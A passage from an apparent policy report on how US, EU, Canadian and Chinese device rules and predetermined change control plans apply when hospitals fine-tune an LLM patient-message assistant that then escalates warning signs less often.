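If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the manufacturer usually only has to record the change. If the answer to question 3a, 3b or 4 is yes, the manufacturer usually has to submit a new 510(k).

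For training on staff replies, the answer to questions 1 and 2 is no. If the hospital later removed its adapter, the answer to question 2 would be yes, because removing it would restore the cleared model exactly. For further training to make the model escalate more often, the answer to question 2 would probably be no, because that training could also alter other behaviour.

### Which questions should catch the loss of escalation

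Question 3a covers new causes of known hazards as well as new hazards. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer adds a new calculated measure to a brain-activity monitor. Misdiagnosis was already a known risk of the device, but an error in the new calculation would be a new cause of it, so the FDA expects a new 510(k). For the message assistant, the known hazard is that a patient with a blood clot isn't told to seek care, and training on replies that omit this advice is a new cause.

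The harm counts as serious because the FDA's definition includes any injury that needs professional treatment. The only remaining question is whether the cleared device already controls the new cause of that harm. The assistant's main control is its safety training, which is stored in the weights the hospital changed. A separate filter for mentions of chest pain would help only with the messages it caught.

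The FDA illustrates question 3b with two versions of a change to a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In the first, the manufacturer widens the permitted movement of the instrument's tip. The manufacturer's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but the FDA still expects a new 510(k) because the robot no longer meets the original limit. In the second, the manufacturer improves the calculation to reduce false stops and the robot still meets the original limit, so the answer to question 3b is no.

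The answer to 3b for the assistant therefore depends on its specification. If the specification requires correct escalation on at least 97% of warning-sign messages, a result of 95% is like the case of the robot with the wider limit, and a result of 97.5% is like the case of the other robot. If the manufacturer never specified an escalation rate, the hospital has no limit to compare its result with.

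Question 4 fits the assistant best. In the FDA's closest example, a manufacturer enhances the detection algorithm in an intensive-care alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms. This changes the alarm's sensitivity (the share of dangerous rhythms it detects) and specificity (the share of harmless rhythms it ignores). The FDA expects a new 510(k) even though the manufacturer meant to improve the alarm. The assistant's escalation rate is its sensitivity, so a fall from 98% to 95% is the same kind of change.

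The table shows how a hospital might answer with and without an escalation test.

| Question | Only task accuracy measured | Escalation measured too |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only cybersecurity? | No | No |
| 2. Only a return to specification? | No | No |
| 3a. New or altered risk of serious harm? | "No", if nobody thinks of missing advice as a possible effect | Yes, with 20 new failures in 500 messages |
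| 3b. Altered safeguard? | "No", if staff see the change as one of style | Yes, if the specification requires 97% |
| 4. Significant effect on clinical performance? | Uncertain, since a gain in accuracy can also count as significant | Yes |
| Likely decision | Record the change | File a new 510(k) |

The hospital that measured only accuracy would be applying the flowchart wrongly. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider unintended consequences and, if nobody can estimate the probability of harm, to judge the risk by its severity alone. A possible loss of escalation would then count as a serious risk even without a test. But this rule helps only if someone at the hospital thinks of escalation, whereas a test that includes escalation makes the loss hard to overlook.

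### Why the judgement comes before the test

The FDA wants manufacturers to assess a change's risks first and then use routine testing to confirm the decision. Good test results can't reverse a finding that the change could significantly affect safety. If the results are unexpected, the manufacturer goes back to the start of the flowchart. This order is cautious, but the testing works as a check only if it covers the behaviour that got worse. A hospital that tested only style and accuracy would get the results it expected and go ahead, even if other behaviour had got worse.

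The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous update. This prevents small accepted losses from adding up over several updates. The manufacturer must also assess changes made at the same time, both separately and together. A new adapter and a shorter prompt might each do little harm alone but together remove most of the model's warnings.

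The FDA wrote this guidance with conventional code in mind. The agency notes that changes are less likely to have unintended effects when the software has clearly separated modules. A language model has no such separation, since the same weights produce replies about appointments and chest pain. The FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same. Full fine-tuning of 8 billion weights seems closer to a rewrite than a patch. An adapter is harder to classify, because it leaves the original weights intact but is used in every calculation.

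### Changes that stay in the manufacturer's files

If the manufacturer decides not to submit a new 510(k), it must still control the change through its quality management system. ISO 13485, which has been part of the US rules since February 2026, requires the manufacturer to judge how much the change matters for the device's function, performance, safety and intended use. The manufacturer must also review, verify and approve the change before release, and validate it where appropriate. The 2017 guidance still cites the older rules, but they impose similar duties in practice.

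FDA investigators can ask to see these records. The manufacturer's next 510(k) should also describe earlier changes made without a new filing, if they concern matters that the original application covered. The agency may therefore take years to discover that a change needed a new 510(k). A hospital without a quality management system for designing devices may have no such records.

A design change triggers verification under these rules, but Lenz points out that generative AI can drift without any distinct change. This is less of a problem for customer fine-tuning, because someone starts each training run at a known time. However, that person may not work for the manufacturer or know about the rules.

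The FDA may change which modifications to generative AI need review and which only need to be recorded. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it asks which changes should stay inside the quality management system, according to Innolitics. Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. They list three sources of change from the paper: the manufacturer's own updates and retraining, the model's continuing evolution, and updates by the foundation model's developer. The list doesn't include training by the customer. Covington warn that formal policy could be months or years away, so the 2017 flowchart may remain in use for some time.

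### The stricter US test for class III devices

The trigger is different for a class III device with premarket approval (PMA). Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), as reproduced by the online law collection Lexaris, the manufacturer must file a PMA supplement and get it approved before making "a change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer is also mainly responsible for deciding whether a supplement is necessary.

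This wording drops "significantly", so even a small effect on safety requires a supplement. It also drops "could", so a manufacturer might argue that it needs a supplement only if there is evidence of an actual effect. That argument is weak because the manufacturer has to file before making the change, and so before it can see any effect on patients.

The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains that the type of supplement depends mostly on the evidence required. If the message assistant were a class III device, its loss of escalation would probably require a 180-day supplement. The FDA uses these for significant design changes, including software changes, and new preclinical testing is usually enough. If the agency wanted substantial clinical data, the manufacturer would have to file a panel-track supplement, which involves a full review and possibly a panel of outside advisers. For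 a minor software change, the manufacturer can request a real-time supplement, which it and the FDA review together in a meeting or similar forum.

Manufacturers of PMA devices must also report many changes that don't need a supplement, though they can leave out trivial ones such as a new label colour. They do this in the periodic reports required as a condition of approval, so the FDA would probably learn of a harmless fine-tuning run within about a year. Manufacturers of 510(k) devices have no comparable duty.

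### Approval by a notified body in the EU

In the EU, the trigger depends on the device's risk class. For a class III device, the notified body certifies the technical documentation of that particular product. Under Annex IX of the MDR, later changes follow three steps:

1. The manufacturer judges whether a planned change could affect the device's safety and performance, or the conditions prescribed for its use.
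2. If it could, the manufacturer informs the notified body before making the change.
3. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

This test is broader than either US test. It covers possible effects, as the 510(k) rule does, but does not require them to be significant. If the message assistant is in class III, its manufacturer would have to report the fine-tuning even before measuring escalation. A hospital that became the manufacturer by modifying the assistant would have no certificate of its own to supplement, so it would have to apply for its first one.

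For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality management system and examines technical documentation for only a sample of products. The manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Retraining a single model may change neither. Notified bodies address this gap in their contracts with manufacturers, which must set out how to report changes to an approved design or intended use. If the assistant were in class IIb, whether retraining it requires a new review could therefore depend on a contract that the hospital has never seen.

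The EU's most detailed guidance on software changes, MDCG 2020-3, has a narrow scope. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states' device authorities work together, published it in 2020 and revised it in 2023. Its software flowchart classes a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a simple bug fix or a security update. Retraining would probably count as a changed algorithm, regardless of its effect on escalation.

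However, the MDCG wrote this flowchart only for older devices still sold under certificates from before the MDR. A significant change to the design or intended purpose of such a device ends its transition period, and the manufacturer then needs a full MDR certificate. The message assistant is a new product, so the guidance doesn't formally apply to it. Manufacturers and notified bodies often use the flowchart for newer devices anyway because they don't have a better one.

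### Substantial modification under the AI Act

From August 2028, the AI Act's test for changes will also apply to high-risk AI systems in medical devices. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

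The hospital's fine-tuning counts as an unplanned change unless the manufacturer covered it in the original assessment. The intended purpose is the same, so whether the change requires a new review depends on whether it affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state in the instructions for use the accuracy levels and the metrics it used. If the instructions state an escalation rate of 97%, a fall to 95% clearly affects compliance. If they state only the share of acceptable replies, the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original, and someone would have to show that the drop in escalation breaches another requirement, such as keeping the remaining risks acceptable.

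The Act is also inconsistent about how much proof is needed to classify a change as a substantial modification. Its definition covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result, but a recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, covers changes that "may affect" compliance. Under the recital's wording, an untested fine-tuning run would probably qualify. But the definition has more legal weight, and a hospital could use it to argue that nobody has proved any effect on compliance. The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which could resolve this.

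The AI Act is clearer than US law about a model that never leaves the hospital. It requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user. The Act's high-risk rules will generally cover a device already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A hospital that fine-tuned an older assistant in 2029 might therefore bring that assistant under the rules for the first time.

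In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives for the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the Act fits with the MDR. They expect one conformity assessment, under the MDR's procedure, to cover both laws. They also repeat the Act's exception for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A manufacturer still has to check separately whether a change could affect safety and performance and whether it affects compliance with the AI Act.

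### Two different tests in Canada and China

In Canada, manufacturers of class III and IV devices must apply to amend their licence before making a significant change, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For class II devices, the main clinical change that requires an amendment is a change in the device's purpose or the conditions for which the manufacturer sells it. A class II assistant could therefore lose much of its escalation behaviour without needing a licence amendment. However, Canada might well put the message assistant in class III because a wrong reply could put a patient in immediate danger.

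In its 2022 guideline on AI devices, China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, separates changes to the algorithm from updates that only add training data. Algorithm changes usually count as major. An update that only adds data is major if the device's performance is statistically different from its performance at the last registration, using the same test set and measures. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the update within its quality system.

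If the hospital's fine-tuning counted as a data update and the registered test included its 500 warning-sign messages, the loss of escalation would count as major (p = 0.004). If the test had only 50 such messages, the same loss would probably not be significant. The Chinese rule therefore depends heavily on a large, well-chosen test at registration. Its advantage over the other triggers is that nobody has to predict what the training will do. It also treats gains and losses alike. The rise in accuracy from 84% to 88% on 2,000 replies is statistically significant, so it could alert the regulator to the update even if nobody had measured escalation.

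### Enforcement against unreviewed changes

The best-known US case about unreviewed software changes concerns the Alaris infusion pump, made by Becton Dickinson (BD). In February 2020 BD stopped most shipments because changes to the pump's software needed FDA clearance. It then submitted a single application covering the changes made since the earlier clearances, and the FDA granted clearance in July 2023. In December 2024 BD agreed to pay $175 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the pump's problems.

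A hardware case is closer to the message assistant's, because in both the intended use stayed the same while performance got worse. In March 2025 the FDA sent Dexcom a warning letter for changing a material in its glucose sensors without filing a new 510(k). The agency objected that sensors with the new material were less accurate, which put patients who used the readings to choose insulin doses at greater risk.

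BD and Dexcom made the changes themselves, had the test data and were subject to FDA inspection. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model may lack the original test data, and the FDA may never inspect the hospital.

### Whether broad wording is enough

There is a good argument that the existing triggers already cover customer fine-tuning. They depend on a change's effects rather than the technique used, and the FDA treats any software modification as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a patch or a tweak. It is also easy to show that fine-tuning "could" affect safety. In the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, one medical model gave far more unsafe answers than another built from the same weights. A hospital that hasn't tested its model can't know which of the two it resembles. A special rule for fine-tuning would add little and might not cover later techniques.

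This is probably the right reading of the words, but it doesn't give anyone the means to comply. The manufacturer can't assess a training run it doesn't know about. The hospital knows about the run, but its staff may think of it as adjusting settings rather than changing a device's design. Even if they find the FDA's flowchart, they need the manufacturer's risk file to answer question 3a, its performance specifications to answer question 4, and the original test results to compare the new version with the cleared one.

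The US rule has a further gap, because it applies to a person who has the device "in commercial distribution". A hospital that trains its own copy and does not sell it can argue that it distributes nothing. If the hospital started from a general-purpose model, a rule about changes cannot apply, because there is no cleared device to compare with. The hospital would instead have to ask whether it needs a first authorisation.

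A broad reading could also require more applications than anyone would realistically file. If all 40 hospitals retrained their copies four times a year, one product would require 160 FDA applications a year, many of them for harmless updates. Some hospitals would stop fine-tuning, and others would probably continue without asking whether they needed a review.

A trigger based on an observable event would avoid some of these problems. WSGR report that the FDA is considering repeat benchmark tests on a fixed schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model. Software can detect that the weights have changed, so nobody would need to predict the effect of the change. The hospital would run the original escalation test on the new version and keep that version if it passed. If it failed, the hospital would have to restore the old weights or seek a review. The manufacturer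 would have to share its tests with customers or run them itself on the customer's version.

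## Change control plans approved in advance

A manufacturer that expects to keep changing its device can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes and the tests each one has to pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release a listed change without the new application it would otherwise need. The fictional manufacturer's 40 customers might together retrain their copies 160 times a year, and in principle one plan could replace all those applications.

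### The statute and the guidance

Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the manufacturer compared it with. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for industry, explains that section 515C covers all kinds of device, not only software, and that plans are optional.

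If another company uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The company therefore can't justify a weaker product by pointing to an update the FDA never reviewed.

The FDA also accepts plans with De Novo applications. In those cases it expects to write special controls, which bind every device of that type and may include requirements for the plan. The first authorised device whose medical advice comes from a language model may well go through De Novo, so its plan could influence later ones.

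The FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued it on 18 August 2025 to replace a version of 4 December 2024 with the same title (FDA, 2024), according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). Little of substance seems to have changed. Both versions have the same three parts, the same six examples and the same flowchart on the same page (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The permitted types of change had also barely moved since the draft of April 2023 (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*), so they date essentially from a time when few hospitals used language models.

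### The three parts of a plan

The Description of Modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends "only a limited number of modifications", each specific enough to test. They can be

- improvements in measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind;
- new sources or types of input, such as another make of scanner;
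- certain changes in use, such as better performance for a defined group of patients.

The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make each change, whether software or a person will implement it, and whether all devices will get the same version.

The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test the changes. It has four components.

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out | A question the FDA suggests answering |
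|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label and store new data, and keep test data away from developers | If it uses a test set repeatedly, how will it avoid fitting the model to that set? |
| Retraining | Which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining | If it retrains only some parts, how will it protect the others? |
| Performance evaluation | Study design, measures, pass marks and statistical tests | How will it check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't cost too much specificity? |
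| Update procedures | How it will install updates, inform users, revise labelling and monitor results | When will it go back to an earlier version? |

The performance evaluation must cover both the intended improvement and any specifications that the manufacturer didn't mean to change but might have affected. It must also compare each new version with the original device and the version before it. If training for shorter replies weakened escalation, the evaluation should detect this, provided that the device's specifications include an escalation rate.

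If a version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep retesting until a version passed by luck.

The Impact Assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes. For each change, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with a version that has only that change. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do together, and explains how the planned tests control the risks.

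The FDA must accept every change in a plan before authorising it. If the agency and the manufacturer can't resolve a problem with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it, and the agency may still authorise the device. An ambitious plan can therefore delay the device's authorisation without preventing it.

### From plan to released update

When the manufacturer wants to make a change, it asks two questions:

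1. Does the Description of Modifications include this change? If not, the ordinary tests for a new review apply.
2. Did the manufacturer follow the Modification Protocol, and did the new version meet its specifications? If so, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system and releases it. If not, it will probably need a new marketing submission, because a plan contains only changes that would normally require one.

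Suppose the fictional manufacturer had a plan for retraining the assistant on a hospital's replies, and the plan used the hospital's 2-point margin for escalation. The fine-tuned version would fail, as it did in the hospital's own test. The manufacturer couldn't release that version under the plan, but it could apply for a new 510(k).

The FDA doesn't see the test results before release. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. It summarises the changes in its next marketing submission, but the agency doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. Safety therefore depends mostly on the pass marks in the plan. If the plan has a pass mark for accuracy but none for escalation, and the device's specifications don't cover escalation either, the manufacturer could release a less safe model while following the plan. Without a plan, it would at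 least have had to ask whether the change could significantly affect safety.

A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it needs a new submission that includes the plan again. Changes to the plan itself usually need a submission too. A special 510(k), which is a quicker application for changes to a company's own device, may be enough if well-established test methods exist.

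### Labelling and the penalty for departing from the plan

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the manufacturer should describe what it changed and how, the data it used and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, the code that regulators and hospitals use to trace a product, a new version or model needs a new one.

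The labelling must match the version that the user has, including any changes made for that site. If the manufacturer announced an improvement that one hospital hadn't yet received, that hospital's labelling would be misleading. A manufacturer with 40 separately tuned copies would have to keep 40 accurate descriptions of performance.

The FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan "would generally cause the device to be adulterated and misbranded". Under device law, a device can be adulterated because it lacks a required approval, and misbranded because the manufacturer didn't file a required 510(k), even if it is uncontaminated and its label is accurate. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the government can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. A manufacturer can leave a planned change unmade, or file a new submission for it, without departing from the plan.

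These penalties fit a company that ships products better than a hospital that retrains a copy it already owns. A separate provision forbids acts that make a device adulterated or misbranded while someone holds it for sale after shipment. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a doctor's conviction under this provision for reusing single-use needle guides. The court reasoned that the doctor held the guides for sale because treatment used them up. Treatment doesn't use up software, so it is uncertain whether the same reasoning would apply to a hospital's model.

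### Whether a plan can cover training by a customer

The FDA wrote the guidance for AI devices that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time". According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the August 2025 version keeps this scope and still includes automatic updates. A plan therefore suits arrangement (a), in which the manufacturer tunes its own device for each hospital. It does not cover a hospital that buys an authorised device and retrains it on its own initiative, because the manufacturer neither planned the change nor controls it.

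As a middle course, the manufacturer could write a plan that lets hospitals run the training with its software and tests. The FDA neither permits nor forbids this. Section 515C exempts a change that is consistent with the plan, which arguably leaves open who makes the change. But the FDA requires manufacturers to make changes under their own quality systems, so the hospital would have to follow the manufacturer's procedures, much as a contractor does, and the manufacturer would have to be able to check that it did. The FDA's list of questions mentions hospital technicians only as people who might install an update.

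A hospital that starts from a general-purpose model has no authorised device and so no plan to follow. A hospital that relies on the practitioner exemption also has no plan, because it never files the marketing submission in which the FDA would review one.

#### Specific changes within the intended use

A plan to train on whatever replies a hospital has collected would probably be too vague to approve, because the manufacturer has to specify the resulting performance in advance, and the same training method can produce different behaviour with different data. A plan to train a small adapter on screened replies, with a pass mark for each safety behaviour, would have a better chance of approval.

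The agency was itself unsure how specific planned changes can be, given the nature of generative AI. Guerrieri (2025) raised the question in *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental health devices that use the technology.

Planned changes must aim to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, so adopting a hospital's house style could qualify if the device stayed as safe and effective as before.

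The limit on intended use is stricter. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists slight adaptations of the intended use among the acceptable changes, but section 515C requires the device to stay within its intended use. The FDA has some flexibility only over the indications for use, the more detailed statement of which patients and conditions the device is for. It might accept, for example, a planned change that lets the device work with an additional component. A language model should also be tested after training to check that it stays within its intended use, since it can start giving dosing advice without anyone having planned it.

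The FDA advises that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, to show whether a device works beyond its training sites. This is awkward for a model tuned to one hospital, because testing on messages from other hospitals wouldn't show whether the assistant gives the right local clinic or interprets local patients' messages correctly. The plan would need to justify testing on messages from the same hospital that were held back from training, preferably alongside a shared test from elsewhere.

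#### Automatic and local changes

The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes without human review, though it regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what an automatic update may do and encourages them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. It has accepted a boundary of this general kind for UpDoc's insulin calculator, whose dosing logic must stay deterministic through later changes. A "train on your own letters" button would count as automatic if the software installed every version that passed its tests, and as manual if an employee of the manufacturer reviewed the results and approved each version.

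The guidance on local adaptation is the part closest to customer fine-tuning. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer may modify devices differently for a patient, a provider, a care unit or a hospital, but the manufacturer must state in the plan which local factors or conditions warrant a difference. An obvious example is a hospital where most patients write in Spanish. If a hospital only prefers shorter letters, the case is weaker, and the manufacturer might have to show that patients there understand them better.

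The manufacturer may also need to monitor local versions differently from a version shared by all 40 hospitals, because a fault in a local version can show up at only one hospital, among far fewer patients.

### The FDA's six examples

An appendix to the guidance describes six imaginary devices and shows which changes their plans would cover.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
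|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion analysis for clinicians | Two more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | A heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
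| Shoulder ultrasound aid | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a group of children |
| Feeding-tube check on X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging used with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | A new patient population; a new dose of the drug |

None of the devices uses a language model, and in every example the manufacturer makes the change. The intensive-care alarm's plan is still a useful pattern for the message assistant, because it allows a change that improves one measure only if the device keeps detecting danger nearly as well as the original.

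The ventilator software comes closest to site-by-site tuning. Its manufacturer lacked data on patients with a particular condition, so it planned to retrain the model when data became available and install the new version only at the sites concerned. In one scenario, the manufacturer had to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the plan. The FDA then expects a new submission, even though the plan included the change itself. The message assistant could also need a new submission if one hospital's clinicians graded replies by their own rules.

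In the skin-lesion example, making the device patient-facing falls outside its plan because the change introduces risks that the plan did not cover. A hospital whose software only drafts replies for nurses would probably also be outside any plan if it removed the nurse from the process.

### How many devices have a plan

Change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28, neurology for 4 and anaesthesiology for 3. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28, and companies from eight other countries made the rest.

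Innolitics counted 12 plans among the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%. The difference from 2024 could easily be due to chance, so these figures are not evidence that plans are becoming more common. The proportion among all AI devices on the market is probably lower, because many predate section 515C. *AEGIS* describes marketed devices as generally locked, meaning the model stays fixed after authorisation.

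There is less evidence on what the plans allow. The prominence of radiology suggests that many concern software for analysing images, for which retraining on more scans and support for more scanners are the obvious changes. One documented case is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under its plan:

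1. The manufacturer divided the data so that no patient appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets.
2. It retrained the model and required the new version to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity.
3. It compared the two versions in subgroups of patients, to confirm that the new one was not inferior.

The same steps would work for the message assistant, but the scoring would be harder. Doctors can mark Fibresolve's diagnosis as right or wrong, while the assistant's plan would need a separate pass mark for each safety behaviour.

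### Equivalents in other countries

Other regulators are adopting similar plans, a trend that Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) calls "burgeoning".

| Rules | Who reviews the plan | What happens when the manufacturer makes a planned change |
|---|---|---|
| United States: section 515C | FDA | It tests and records the change, then releases it |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Notified body, in the first conformity assessment | It needs no new assessment under the Act |
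| Proposed revision of the MDR | Notified body | It needs no new authorisation |
| Canada: Health Canada's 2025 guidance | Health Canada | It needs no licence amendment |
| Japan: change plan system, since 2020 | The national regulator | It notifies the regulator beforehand |

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A model that a hospital retrains occasionally may not count as one that "continues to learn", but this may not matter much because the Act's general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

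The European rule could help hospitals more than the American one. If the original provider planned for the hospital's fine-tuning and the hospital followed that plan, the fine-tuning would not be a substantial modification, so the hospital would not become the provider under the AI Act. The hospital's position under the MDR would need to be checked separately.

The AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider might therefore submit a description as brief as "periodic retraining on local data", which the FDA would almost certainly reject. Notified bodies will have to decide how much more detail to require, and their requirements may differ.

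The European Commission's proposal to revise the MDR would bring change plans into European device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that manufacturers would submit the plans with the device application. A hospital using the in-house route under Article 5(5) has no notified body, so it would have nobody to agree a plan with.

Health Canada's guidance follows the American model closely. A plan describes the changes, the protocol for making them and their likely impact, and the device has to stay within its intended use. In Japan, the manufacturer notifies the regulator before each planned change, so the regulator knows how many versions exist and when each one appeared. This difference would matter for fine-tuning, because the FDA might not learn of 160 planned updates to a 510(k) device until the next application or inspection.

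The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA agreed five guiding principles for change control plans in 2023. Plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and they should take account of the product's whole life. The principles aren't binding and don't mention training by customers. Because the three regulators share them, a plan written for one would probably need only moderate changes for the others.

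### Arguments about scope and secrecy

Supporters of advance approval argue that reviewing every update would keep good ones from patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, predicts regulatory bottlenecks without well-designed plans. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that one-off approval suits AI badly because it assumes the product won't change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) considers the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the standout feature of US regulation of medical AI because it sets the limits of acceptable change in advance.

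*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that those boundaries are too narrow, because a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI. But a reviewer can't assess a change that nobody has described, and the manufacturer can still submit other changes in the ordinary way. The FDA also says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

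That reply is convincing for most devices but only partly addresses fine-tuning. A manufacturer can easily foresee that hospitals will want to train a model on their own letters, but not which safety behaviour a particular set of letters will weaken. A plan with few tests could miss the weakened behaviour, so language models need broad testing even when the planned change is narrow.

Critics also complain about secrecy. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Companies don't have to follow this recommendation, and they may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Brown and Szewczyk describe the expected public account as high-level. Existing summaries give little reason for confidence, since only 77 of those for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported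 patients' sex, race or ethnicity.

Manufacturers can reasonably keep test questions private, because published questions can end up in a model's training data. This doesn't justify hiding the pass marks, which can be published without revealing any test messages. A hospital needs to know how large a fall in escalation the plan allows before it can judge whether an update is acceptable for its patients.

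Plans also leave a gap where manufacturers use AI to grade AI. A company might train ten versions of the assistant, have another language model score their replies, and release the version with the best score. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders, and that the agency's 2026 discussion paper doesn't specify the evidence needed for a change that a grader selected. If the grader tends to overlook missing warnings, it may give the best score to a version that omits them and then pass that version in the final test. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected this way under the Modification Protocol. Its proposals are untested, but this one would cost little compared with the training and would catch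 an error that the grader can't detect itself.

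## A change control plan for customer fine-tuning, worked through

The plan below shows what the manufacturer of the message assistant might submit to the FDA if it wanted its 40 hospitals to train the assistant themselves. The plan is illustrative, and no regulator has reviewed or authorised it. Its limits and pass marks are invented, though published trials support several of them. The hospital chooses the training data and starts the run. The manufacturer's software checks the data, trains the adapter and runs the tests, and a manufacturer employee decides whether to release the result.

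### Permitted changes

The plan allows one kind of change, which is training an adapter on a hospital's own replies to make the assistant's answers shorter and more specific to that hospital.

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weights | One LoRA adapter of rank 16; the authorised weights, prompt and filters stay as they are |
| Starting point | The authorised version, never the hospital's previous adapter |
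| Data | 20,000 to 100,000 staff replies from the past two years, all from one hospital |
| Training | At most two passes and 7,000 steps, at a fixed learning rate |
| Clinical tasks | No new ones, such as dosing advice, and no new patient groups |
| Frequency | At most two releases a year for each hospital |

The fixed starting point stops safety losses from building up over several rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three batches of computer code, starting each round from the previous round's model. By the end, the rate of compliance with harmful requests had risen by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 22.9 for Llama-3-8B.

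### Data checks

The software removes names and duplicates, and puts all of each patient's messages in either the training set or the local test set. It then looks for replies that would teach the model something unsafe, and there may be many. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, used an AI model to score 100,000 answers from a collection of medical consultations, and only 27.68% scored as relatively safe.

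About 10,000 of the hospital's 100,000 replies answer messages that mention a warning sign. If 30% of those replies leave out written advice because staff phoned the patient, clinicians must rewrite or remove 3,000 replies. Reading these at a minute each takes 50 hours, and rewriting them takes longer.

Automatic screening could reduce this work. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage, and leaving them out preserved safety without any special safety data. However, a large gradient often means only that the model gave the reply a low probability, so this filter might also remove the local facts the hospital wanted the model to learn.

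Shi and colleagues tested a different screen, which ranks examples by how well they preserve safe answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies 57.3% of the time after training on all 25,000 candidate examples and 69.3% after training on the best-ranked 20,000. But dropping 5,000 examples at random gave 62.9%, so nearly half the gain may have come from using fewer examples. The plan therefore uses automatic screening to supplement clinicians' reading, not replace it.

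### Safeguards during training

#### Mixing in safety examples

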